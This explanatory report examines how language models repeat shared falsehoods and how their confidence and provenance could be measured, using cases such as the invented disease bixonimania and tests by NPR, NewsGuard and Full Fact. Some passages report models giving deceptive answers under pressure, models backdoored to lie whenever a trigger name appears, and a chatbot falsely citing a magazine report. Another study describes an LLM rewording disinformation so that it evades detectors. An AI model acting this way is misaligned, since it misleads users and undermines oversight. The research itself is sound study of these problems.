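Shared training text is the most obvious cause of shared errors. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to large web collections, such as Common Crawl, that many developers probably use. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites studies in which models replicated errors from their training data, and Churina, Slocum and their colleagues implanted false answers directly through finetuning. Models can therefore learn errors from training text. But neither Kim and colleagues nor Kohli traced the shared errors to particular text, and Fortuna and Bertalanič state that their correlations don't identify a cause.

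The best experiment on where the similarity between models begins tested metaphors rather than facts. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, took a model that had completed only the first phase of training and taught it to write metaphors, using examples on unrelated topics. It already favoured one image for most of the topics they tested, such as a river for time. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich didn't displace the river, but adding five to seven copies did. They conclude that later training mostly brings out preferences from the first phase. In a preliminary check, however, frequency in the training text alone did not predict which answers a model would favour.

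Models also train on one another's outputs. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that this makes their writing less varied, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) warns that mixing several models' outputs may not restore the variety, because different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Neither paper shows that factual errors spread between companies this way, but it is plausible, since a model wrote the documents that implanted false claims in Slocum's experiments.

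Models that use similar methods could make the same mistake without sharing a source, like the chick sexers who all used one rule of thumb. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.391 to 0.456. This is consistent with similar reasoning leading to similar mistakes, but doesn't establish it.

When models agree on an answer marked wrong, the mistake is sometimes in the answer key. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both marked wrong, they chose the same option 10 times out of 14 (71%), compared with an expected 38%. But on one question all four models chose D where the key gave B, and Ding suspects that a few of the questions are ambiguous or mislabelled.

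### When agreement is still informative

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies solve problems separately. The table shows how often their most common answer was right overall, how often it was right when all four agreed, and how often all four gave the same wrong answer.

| Test | Right overall | Right when unanimous | Same wrong answer from all four |
|---|---|---|---|
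| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA, graduate science | 36.9% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 45.8% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

On all three tests, unanimous agreement was a useful sign that an answer was correct. It was close to proof only in mathematics, where a wrong answer can be almost any number, so models that make separate mistakes rarely give the same one. The other two tests are multiple choice, so there are few wrong answers to choose from and models are more likely to pick the same one. Some of the unanimous errors on GPQA also occurred because every model followed the same convention, such as reporting a quantity in the textbook's usual unit.

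Asking different models also improved accuracy more than asking one model repeatedly. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, the majority answer from 32 attempts by one model was right 43% of the time, while the majority answer from one attempt by each of the four models was right 70% of the time.

Eight models are very unlikely to have all answered 1931 through separate mistakes, because they could have given many other wrong years. Either the year is right or the models got the error from a common source, and asking a ninth model would do little to show which. Asking a model that had the council's records from the opening in its context would help much more.

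Asking models about both a claim and its opposite can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that one number is larger than another and also that it is smaller, both are wrong about at least one of the claims. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs to find a guaranteed minimum of shared error. On three of their datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the minimum that contradictions alone could prove was only 2% to 11%. The test misses errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

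Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, because at least one answer must be wrong however correlated the models are. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of items when it was unanimous and on 63.1% when any judge dissented.

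## Can a false claim gain support as chatbots and publications repeat it?

A false claim can gain published support after someone has invented it. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a student from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, an American relative of the raccoon, to say it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. He had made the name up and gave no source. The journalist Eric Randall reported in *The New Yorker* in 2014 that the nickname had spread to hundreds of websites, to British newspapers and to a book from a university press. By then Wikipedia's article cited a 2010 article in the *Telegraph* as a source for the name.

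This is circular reporting, in which later copies of a claim serve as sources for the claim itself. Dates can expose it. The *Telegraph* can't be the origin of a nickname that was on Wikipedia two years earlier, and anyone can check this because Wikipedia keeps a dated record of every edit. A nickname is an unusual case because, unlike a medical claim, it becomes real if enough people use it.

A chatbot can play Wikipedia's role in this circle. Suppose it finds an unsupported claim on a blog and repeats it to a writer, who puts it in an article without looking for the source. The next time someone asks, the chatbot finds the article and cites it. If developers later collect the article as training text, a new model may learn the claim and state it without a citation. The article adds no evidence because it only repeats the blog's claim. But this circle is harder to trace than the coati's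 because a chatbot's answer usually leaves no public, dated record, so an investigator would find a blog post and an article with no visible connection.

### An eye condition that nobody has

Early in 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly discolours the eyelids. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she wanted to show her students how a language model could turn a passing mention into a full-blown disease.

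The team published two posts on the blogging site Medium, the first on 16 March, and two papers on Preprints.org, a server for research that has not been peer reviewed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 26 April, estimated that the condition affects about 1 in 90,000 people. *Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 6 May, described a four-week trial of blue light.

The second paper described its participants as "made-up" and credited its funding to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". The lead author's name means roughly "the lying loser". A reader who missed these jokes could still have noticed errors in the science. The "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red, and the skin types went up to Z on a scale that has only six types. Three of the nine references have bixonimania in their titles.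 Two of those are dated 2023, the year before the team first published the name, so the paper was citing invented literature as support.

By April 2024, chatbots were describing bixonimania as a real condition, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which is based on an April 2026 report in the journal *Nature*. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some users mentioned bixonimania in their questions, while others asked only about eyelid colour and blue light.

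When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

In November 2024, bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence in its discussion describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the problem "linked to blue light exposure" and cites the second preprint. The article also states that research on the mechanism "is underway", although the preprint's abstract had called for that research rather than reporting that it had begun.

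The sentence also appears alongside real data. Patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. A reader could easily take this as support for bixonimania, although the study had no control group and recorded screen time rather than exposure to blue light.

*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* made enquiries, according to the newsletter aicentral. Preprints.org withdrew Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* on 10 April for "fabricated and non-authentic content", almost two years after posting it. Several chatbots then began describing the condition as invented.

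An error soon spread along with the correction. In May a viral thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania, but aicentral points out that this number is OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives in a day.

### Live search or training?

Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment mainly as a lesson about training data, and she expected her pages to reach the models through Common Crawl. But Copilot and Gemini almost certainly found the pages for their earliest answers by searching the web. Those answers appeared by the end of April 2024, only about six weeks after the first blog post, and developers normally stop collecting training text months before they release a model.

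Some answers may not have depended on either route. A user who asks whether bixonimania could explain their pink eyelids has already supplied the name, the symptom and the suggestion that the condition exists, so a model can agree without having found anything about the condition.

The record doesn't show whether later answers drew on training data or web search. By 2025 the posts and preprints could have been in new training text, but they were also still online. Asking the same models with web search turned off would have helped to identify the source, but neither Osmanovic Thunström's interview nor Smithsonian's account describes such a test. The source of the 2026 corrections is no easier to determine. A chatbot with web access could have found *Nature*'s report on the day it appeared, whereas a correction through training would have appeared only in a new model.

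The case is good evidence that chatbots and a journal each repeated the same invention, but weaker evidence that either one led the other to do so. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the *Cureus* article made chatbots treat the condition as more real, which is plausible, but she doesn't compare their answers before and after it was published. She also suspects that researchers cite papers they haven't read because AI tools compile their references, but nothing in the article shows how Banchhor and colleagues found the preprint.

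### When someone has already published a denial

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests leading chatbots on false news claims. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024. A year later they always answered, and repeated the falsehood 35% of the time, almost double the rate in August 2024. NewsGuard blames web searches that return unreliable pages, some of which propagandists had planted.

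A more recent test gave a better result. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American radio network NPR worked with NewsGuard on 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each narrative, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the falsehood was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

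The grade depended on whether the answer began by denying the claim or challenging the premise, whether it analysed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunking, one that did none as a complete failure, and any other as "muddled". A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically.

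In the test reported in Abu-Fadel (2026), *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, the chatbots debunked the propaganda claims about three quarters of the time. They failed to challenge the claims in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages (15%). The remaining chatbot answers, roughly 33, were muddled.

The 300 results aren't independent, because each narrative produced 12 of the chatbot answers and eight of the search pages, so a single well-covered story could shift both totals. If they were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The scoring favored search engines, since one accurate link anywhere on the first page was enough to pass, even if few users would have clicked on it. The chatbots' advantage on these questions is probably real, but 15 narratives are too few to estimate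 its size.

AI summaries above the search results debunked most of the claims but failed more often than the ordinary links below them. Google produced 27 of the 62 summaries and mostly got them right. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and usually failed to debunk the claim. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still offered useful context and links.

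A chatbot can make a false claim look better supported by attributing it to a reputable publication. A video imitating the French magazine *Le Point* claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, and pro-Russian websites spread it. Meta AI then attributed the claim to a report by *Le Point*, although the magazine had published no such report. It mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

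In NPR's test, a chatbot's search could turn up a denial, because NewsGuard had fact-checked every narrative and other outlets had covered many of the events. By contrast, for almost two years every page about bixonimania presented it as real, apart from jokes that a reader could miss. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and his colleagues found a similar pattern in false narratives with little credible coverage. Abu-Fadel reports that models rejected 93% of the false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers don't choose claims at random, so the published checks may not account for the whole difference.

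Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that chatbots usually give better answers if the user asks them to look at the evidence and sources again. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy in the memory tests by Xiang and colleagues, but a chatbot with web access can search again and find new information.

### Answers before and after a fact check

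From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They put it to three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5 just before publishing their article, when no denial yet existed, and again afterwards.

In August Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from afterwards, and many entries cover more than one model. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the list or compare it with NPR's percentages.

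Most of the errors involved pictures or video. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window as real. NPR's questions described events in words, and a model can look up a described event more easily than the origin of a picture.

After Full Fact published its articles, every model that had been wrong about the aircraft window gave the right answer. Grok also corrected itself about a fake image of burning ambulances, and one Gemini model corrected itself about a false story that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Both cited Full Fact's articles. Of the six later entries, five are errors that continued and one is a new error by Grok. It had attributed a false quotation about Britain to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. After the fact check was published, Grok dropped the quotation but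 claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

These corrections help users, but a chatbot that cites Full Fact's article is repeating it without confirming it. A mistake in the article would spread the same way.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and reported that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, so the fact checks were probably already online, and the results don't show how the website would have answered on the first day. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves, which could explain some of the errors about images.

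### The same message in different words

A repeated claim also gains support when people believe it or pass it on. Social media campaigns have long posted the same message word for word from many accounts, a tactic known as copypasta. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could make this tactic more effective by rewording each copy.

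The researchers took copied posts from two American campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 presidential election was stolen and the other that a secret elite had planned the COVID-19 pandemic. They used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the posts. The paraphrases had 44% more varied vocabulary and were only about 7% less similar in meaning. The researchers then showed 1,200 people identical copies, paraphrased copies or unrelated control posts. They had preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

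Neither paraphrases nor identical copies reliably raised belief. On a six-point scale, people who read the paraphrases rated the exact claim 0.13 points truer than the control group did, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.29. For identical copies, the difference was 0.01 points. The illusory truth effect is usually larger, but these claims were famous and most participants already rejected them (the average rating was about 2.5).

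Reading the paraphrases did raise people's estimates of how many others agreed with the campaign's broad story, by 1.73 points on the study's measure (0.25 to 3.21). With identical copies, the estimate rose by 1.20 points (−0.28 to 2.68), which could be chance. The difference between the two was 0.53 points (−0.96 to 2.02), which could also be chance, so the study doesn't show that paraphrasing works better than copying.

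The effects differed by political party. In the control group, Republicans rated the exact claims at 3.93 and Democrats at 2.01. Reading paraphrases raised Republicans' belief by 0.30 points more than Democrats', and their estimate of consensus by 3.4 points more. Perceived consensus also rose more among people who knew less about the topic. None of these subgroup comparisons was preregistered, and the interval for the difference in belief, 0.005 to 0.603, barely excludes zero.

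In another study, *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It*, exposure to false content increased people's belief that others accept a claim as much as it increased their own belief in it. Dash and colleagues may have found a clearer effect on perceived consensus than on belief because their participants had already made up their minds about the claims, but not about how many other people agreed.

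Reading identical copies also made people less willing to share such a post than the control group, by 0.19 points, while paraphrases caused no reliable drop. Paraphrases are harder to detect, too. X, formerly Twitter, once announced that it would suppress low-quality posts with duplicate content, but rewording removes the duplication. When Dash and colleagues ran the paraphrases through current detectors of AI-written text, the detectors mostly failed to recognise them.

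## Can a model's confidence separate familiar claims from supported ones?

If a model were less confident about claims that were merely common in its training data than about claims with good evidence, users could tell the two apart. Developers can get a confidence figure from a model in several ways. They usually judge it by its calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time.

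### A perfect score with a hundred hidden errors

A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort n answers into groups by confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with the share it got right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b. The ECE is zero when confidence and accuracy match in every group.

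Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all at 80% confidence, and 800 are right. Its expected calibration error is zero. But 100 of the questions concern widely repeated falsehoods, and the model gets all of them wrong, so it is right on 800 of the other 900, or 89%. Its confidence is 80 points too high on the repeated falsehoods and 9 points too low on the other questions, and the two errors cancel. Measuring the two groups separately would give an average gap of 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 8.9 = 16 points, but someone would have to know which questions involve repeated falsehoods.

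Calibration also doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In this example, the AUROC is 50%, no better than chance, because every answer has the same confidence.

### Where the figure comes from

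The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gave to the words of its answer. This probability tends to follow the share of training pages that continue the same way, so each reprint of the misprinted bridge year can raise the probability of that year. Repetition within a conversation can also raise it, through the attention heads that copy earlier text.

Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Lin and colleagues taught models to express uncertainty in words in 2022, and a year later Tian and colleagues found that asking for confidence could work better than reading token probabilities, according to the history in Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. But the model predicts the percentage as it does any other text, so confident wording elsewhere in the training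 data or the context could push it up. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced the stated confidence to internal components that respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models stated higher confidence in the same partial solution, on average, when the context contained additional material.

A third method shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and measures the probability that the model replies "True". Kadavath and colleagues described this measure, called P(True), in 2022. It does not penalise a true answer for unusual wording. But if most of the training text endorses a false claim, "True" may still be the most likely reply.

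Agreement across repeated samples needs no access to probabilities. Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which takes the most common of many answers, as a way to raise accuracy, and Ding points out that its use as a confidence score came later. Semantic entropy, from Kuhn and colleagues in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

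H is zero when every answer has the same meaning. If 70% of a model's answers are 1931 and 30% are 1913, H is 0.61. If more websites copied the misprinted year, 1931, and a model trained on them gave it in 95% of its answers, H would fall to 0.20, even though nobody had checked the year.

Probes are classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. Azaria and Mitchell used them in 2023 to detect false statements. A probe measures how closely the activations for an answer resemble those for true answers in the probe's training examples. Repetition in the model's training can create that resemblance, since ordinary probes classified most of Slocum's implanted claims as true.

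### Errors that come back every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared these signals on two kinds of error. They asked trivia and science questions of four open models, ranging from 7 billion to 12 or 14 billion parameters. Whenever a model's first answer was wrong, they drew 15 more, and they counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the models and the two question sets.

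| Signal | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| P(True) | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 86–96% | 75–86% |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 89–98% | 81–93% |

Semantic entropy was among the best signals for errors that varied but nearly useless for errors the model repeated, as its formula implies. Larger models made fewer of the varied errors but no fewer of the repeated ones. Tan and colleagues did not trace any of these errors to repeated text, so their experiment shows what happens once a model has a fixed wrong answer, but not what caused it.

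The second model helped because its errors were often different. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Requiring both models to repeat the same error is a much stricter test of overlap than requiring them to give the same wrong answer once, so this figure is less encouraging than it seems next to the correlated errors between models reported earlier.

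Results were similar for newer models on easier questions. Meyer and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 99 trivia questions. The AUROC was 94% and 96% respectively for the stated percentage, but 79% and 77% for agreement with three further answers. For two of Sonnet's eight errors and four of DeepSeek's nine, all three further answers repeated the mistake. These figures are imprecise because the models made so few errors.

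A model's stated confidence also depends on how the question is worded. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in equivalent ways, such as asking for the chance of being wrong instead of right, the model's confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average. Rewording alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold.

### Ding's audit of agreement

Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* is the largest test of agreement as a confidence score. In it, 53 people on a graduate computing course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models the same questions 50 times each, producing 265,000 answers. The table covers graduate-level science questions with four options.

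| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The full-size GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than mini. Its expected calibration error was 41 points, against 22 for mini with reasoning. Across all the models and tests, including competition mathematics, the rank correlation between consistency and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, which is positive throughout but never strong.

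Part of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than from knowledge. When Ding shuffled the four options, mini's majority answer had the same content as before on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models tended to avoid option D, regardless of its content.

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and does not reason at length before answering, but a small check on newer models found the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.7's answers agreed with each other more than Claude Sonnet 4.6's did, but were slightly less accurate. Ding separately compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 questions and found that none was clearly best. Meyer and colleagues' preference for stated confidence may therefore depend on using easy questions and having only three extra samples to compare.

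### Does confidence move with the evidence?

A signal that tracks support should change when the evidence changes. Under Bayesian rules, evidence E supports a claim H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), counts against it if P(H | E) is smaller, and is irrelevant if the two are equal. Kim and colleagues, whose GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o results on corrupted passages came up at the start, tested whether three signals follow these rules across several kinds of passage. The signals were stated confidence, token probability and agreement.

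Irrelevant passages lowered GPT-3.5's stated confidence on science questions from 85% to 71% and its accuracy from 67% to 53%, though they should have affected neither. When the researchers added contradictory sentences to a sound passage, so that they made up a third of its sentences, the model's confidence stayed at about 94%.

The passages most relevant to this question gave the right answer but based it on a guess or a vague memory. They hardly changed stated confidence, but they tended to raise token probability and agreement much as sound passages did. These two measures apparently depended more on whether a passage contained the answer than on how well it supported it. Stated confidence did rise when a passage had a more reputable source, although accuracy sometimes fell.

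One weakness of the study as a test of Bayes' rule is that it recorded the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and a passage can change that answer. If a model is 70% sure of one year and then 90% sure of another, its recorded confidence has risen even though its confidence in the first year has fallen sharply. A stricter test would measure confidence in the same claim throughout.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether models give less weight to a claim when it is attributed to someone else. Models judged the probability of a statement about an everyday scene, then judged it again after reading one new sentence. For example, if people are carrying umbrellas over wet ground, it has probably rained, but news of a water festival nearby makes that less likely. Across 15 set-ups, introducing the new sentence as something "you learned" moved the probability in the right direction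 by 16 to 29 points on average. Attributing it to "someone" reduced that movement by only 2 to 9 points in 13 of the set-ups. Jhang does not conclude whether this discount is too small, because the data don't show how large each change should be.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that a proposed answer persuades a model more if the model already favours it, which Bayes' theorem allows, but that the models gave their earlier odds too little weight. Bayes' theorem gives the earlier log-odds a weight of 1, while nine models on arithmetic problems gave them between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.5, a model that starts with odds of 9 to 1 against a claim drops to 3 to 1 against before any new evidence is added.

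### Asking again in a fresh context

A model's confidence in an answer may reflect the conversation that produced the answer. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Confidently Deceptive*. They gave the same model the original question and answer in a new context, without the earlier instructions or confidence reports, and asked how likely the answer was to be true.

In tests of deception, two models, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, sometimes gave misleading answers under pressure without being asked to. In the fresh context, they rated those answers 16% to 56% likely to be true, compared with 77% to 81% for their other answers. When the models had been instructed to state a falsehood, removing the instruction usually raised their rating of the answer somewhat, but the rating stayed low.

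The same procedure could help with repetition, though Asad and colleagues didn't test that. Suppose a model is 90% confident of a claim after reading five retrieved pages and 40% confident without them. The difference shows that the extra confidence came from the pages, but not whether they reported five separate investigations or copied a single source, because a fresh context removes good evidence along with bad. The answer also remains in the fresh context, and its presence alone may make the model rate it as more plausible.

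Re-scoring can do little about falsehoods learned in training, since the same parameters produce the new score. Asad and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name, appeared. On average, two of these models rated their false answers 84% and 87% likely to be true.

### A repetition test for confidence

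A developer can test whether a model's confidence grows with copies of a report. The claim should be one the model can't know from training, such as that an invented warehouse flooded. The developer states in the prompt that one warehouse in ten flooded and that each inspector reports correctly 80% of the time, whether or not there was a flood. A report of flooding is then four times as likely if the warehouse flooded as if it didn't, the same strength of evidence as in the first table of odds. The developer then asks for the probability that the warehouse flooded, using a new session for each condition.

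| Reports in the prompt | Correct confidence | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 |
| One report of flooding | 31% | +1.39 |
| Three copies of that report | 31% | +1.39 |
| Three independent reports of flooding | 88% | +4.16 |
| One report denying that it flooded | 3% | −1.39 |

The last row separates mentioning a claim from endorsing it. A denial contains nearly the same words as the report, so if a model responds to familiar words, its confidence in the claim could rise after a denial when it should fall.

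The prompt must disclose which reports are copies. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that without this information, no fixed rule can be right both when reports are copied and when they are independent. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true and two reports, each 80% reliable, support it. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that the claim is true is 80%. If the reports are independent, it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%. Someone who sees only two matching reports can't tell which probability is right.

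With s for the shift in log-odds from the no-report condition, the weight a model gives to copies is

copy weight = (s_copies − s_one) / (s_independent − s_one)

The copy weight is 0 if the model ignores the copies and 1 if it treats them as independent reports. A model that answers 30%, 60% and 85% in the three conditions has a copy weight of about 0.48, so two extra copies count nearly half as much as two independent reports. Using one report as the baseline, rather than none, also keeps the model's underweighting of the starting odds from distorting the result.

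Several details can distort the measurement. Three reports make a longer prompt than one, so Liu and colleagues matched the number of records and characters between their copied and varied evidence. They also tried some records in both orders. Starting at 10% leaves room for confidence to rise, since, as Jhang notes, a model already at 100% can't show an increase. A percentage is also better here than broad classes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten classes, which would label both 31% and 39% "Unlikely".

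A model succeeds if its copy weight is near 0 for both exact and reworded copies, and its shifts are close to those in the table for one report, independent reports and the denial. A low copy weight alone isn't enough, because a model that always repeated the starting probability, as GPT-6 Luna often did in the experiments by Shao and colleagues, would ignore witnesses' reports as well as copies.

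The strongest models can pass at least part of such a test. When Shao and colleagues replaced one report with a new one from the same source, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol changed their answers by almost exactly the correct amount, and they treated exact and reworded copies alike. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed its answers by 1.2 to 2.8 times the correct amount. Answer format also seems to matter. When Haiku was told not to show its reasoning in a later run, the number of almost exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998, so developers should test the format their users will get.

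A second round should replace the stated reliabilities and source labels with clues found in real documents, such as an agency credit. There would then be no exact correct confidence to compare against, but a model's confidence should be about the same after three copies of a report as after one, and independent reports should raise it. Results from the first round may not carry over. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence between reports only in words, Opus and Sol came within a tenth of a percentage point of the full-information answer in 319 and 435 of 998 cases, respectively, compared with all 998 when they had full information. Some of that drop was unavoidable because the models had less information.

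For real questions with known answers, Shao and colleagues give a way to compare two prompts without knowing the correct probabilities. Let q be the model's confidence, b the correct probability given the evidence, and Y equal to 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Then the expected squared error is

E[(q − Y)²] = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The first part does not depend on the prompt. With enough questions to average out chance, the prompt with the lower average squared error is therefore the one that brings confidence closer to b. Testing is also cheap, at $0.43 to $80 for 14,400 answers, depending on the model.

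### What abstaining costs

A developer can use confidence to decide when a model should decline to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and declining scores 0, the expected value of answering is p − 4(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. This is positive only when p is above 80%.

Suppose the model must either assert that the warehouse flooded or decline. If it treats three copies as independent reports, it will be 88% confident and assert the claim. The real chance is only 31%, so asserting it loses about 2.5 points on average. If the model instead stays at 31% after three independent reports, it will decline and miss an expected gain of about 0.4 points. An "Unsure" option doesn't prevent the first error, since copies moved the models that Metales and colleagues tested from "Unsure" to "True".

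Ding's figures on real questions show that declining to answer when a model's samples disagree avoids wrong answers but also withholds right ones. If GPT-4.1 answers only when at least 80% of its samples agree, it declines 23 of every 100 science questions, which avoids 15 wrong answers and withholds 8 right ones. The error rate among the answers it gives falls from 52% to 48%. Under the same rule, GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning declines 41, avoiding about 25 wrong answers and withholding about 16 right ones, and its error rate falls from 42% to 28%. A stricter threshold would still miss the errors that a model repeats in every sample.

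## Which tools record where a claim came from and whether it was checked?

A person or a program has to record where a claim came from and keep that record with the claim, because a confidence figure doesn't show whether the claim came from three separate reports or from three copies of one.

### A record for one claim

The gossip about Harlow, the envelope supplier, ended up stored as fact because each rewrite left out some information. A fuller record of the remark could have looked like this.

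| Field | Entry on 12 March |
|---|---|
| Original wording | "Someone at the trade fair said Harlow will probably deliver late in April." |
| Speaker | The user, repeating an unnamed person |
| Date | Said on 12 March, about a delivery due on 14 April |
| Evidence root | The person at the trade fair, whose own source is unknown |
| Check, with method and result | None |
| Check again | 15 April |

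The evidence root is the original observation, document or statement that a chain of reports traces back to. The date has two parts, when someone said something and the day they were talking about, because these often differ. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026), a design for an organisation's shared memory, also stores the two separately. The last field is for notes that are true when written but go out of date, such as OpenAI's example of a party planned for next Saturday.

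Where possible, the source should be a link that software can follow. A model can make up a phrase such as "according to the council's records" as easily as any other text. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) argues that if a model makes up a link, a simple lookup can show that the document doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim.

The next table shows the updated record. Its last column gives the probability that the claim is true. As in the first table of odds, this probability starts at 10%, and each independent report is assumed to be four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

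| Date | What arrives | Evidence roots | Check and result | Chance that Harlow will be late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | The remark | 1 | None | 31% |
| 20 March | A colleague's email that Harlow will be late. She heard it from the user | 1 | None | 31% |
| 2 April | A notice from Harlow's paper mill that its orders are running two weeks behind | 2 | Compared with the notice: supported, not settled | 64% |
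| 15 April | A receipt showing that the envelopes came on 14 April | 2 | Compared with the receipt: contradicted | Close to 0% |

The email adds a line to the record but does not add a root. The mill's notice adds a root only provisionally, because the person at the fair may have been talking about the same backlog.

After the correction, the old record should stay in the store, marked as contradicted and linked to a new record that gives the actual delivery date. If someone deleted the old record, the next email repeating the gossip would look like new information. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes the same approach for AI systems that do research. It keeps the claim, the evidence and the result of any check as separate entries, so that a later system can reject a claim without rewriting its history.

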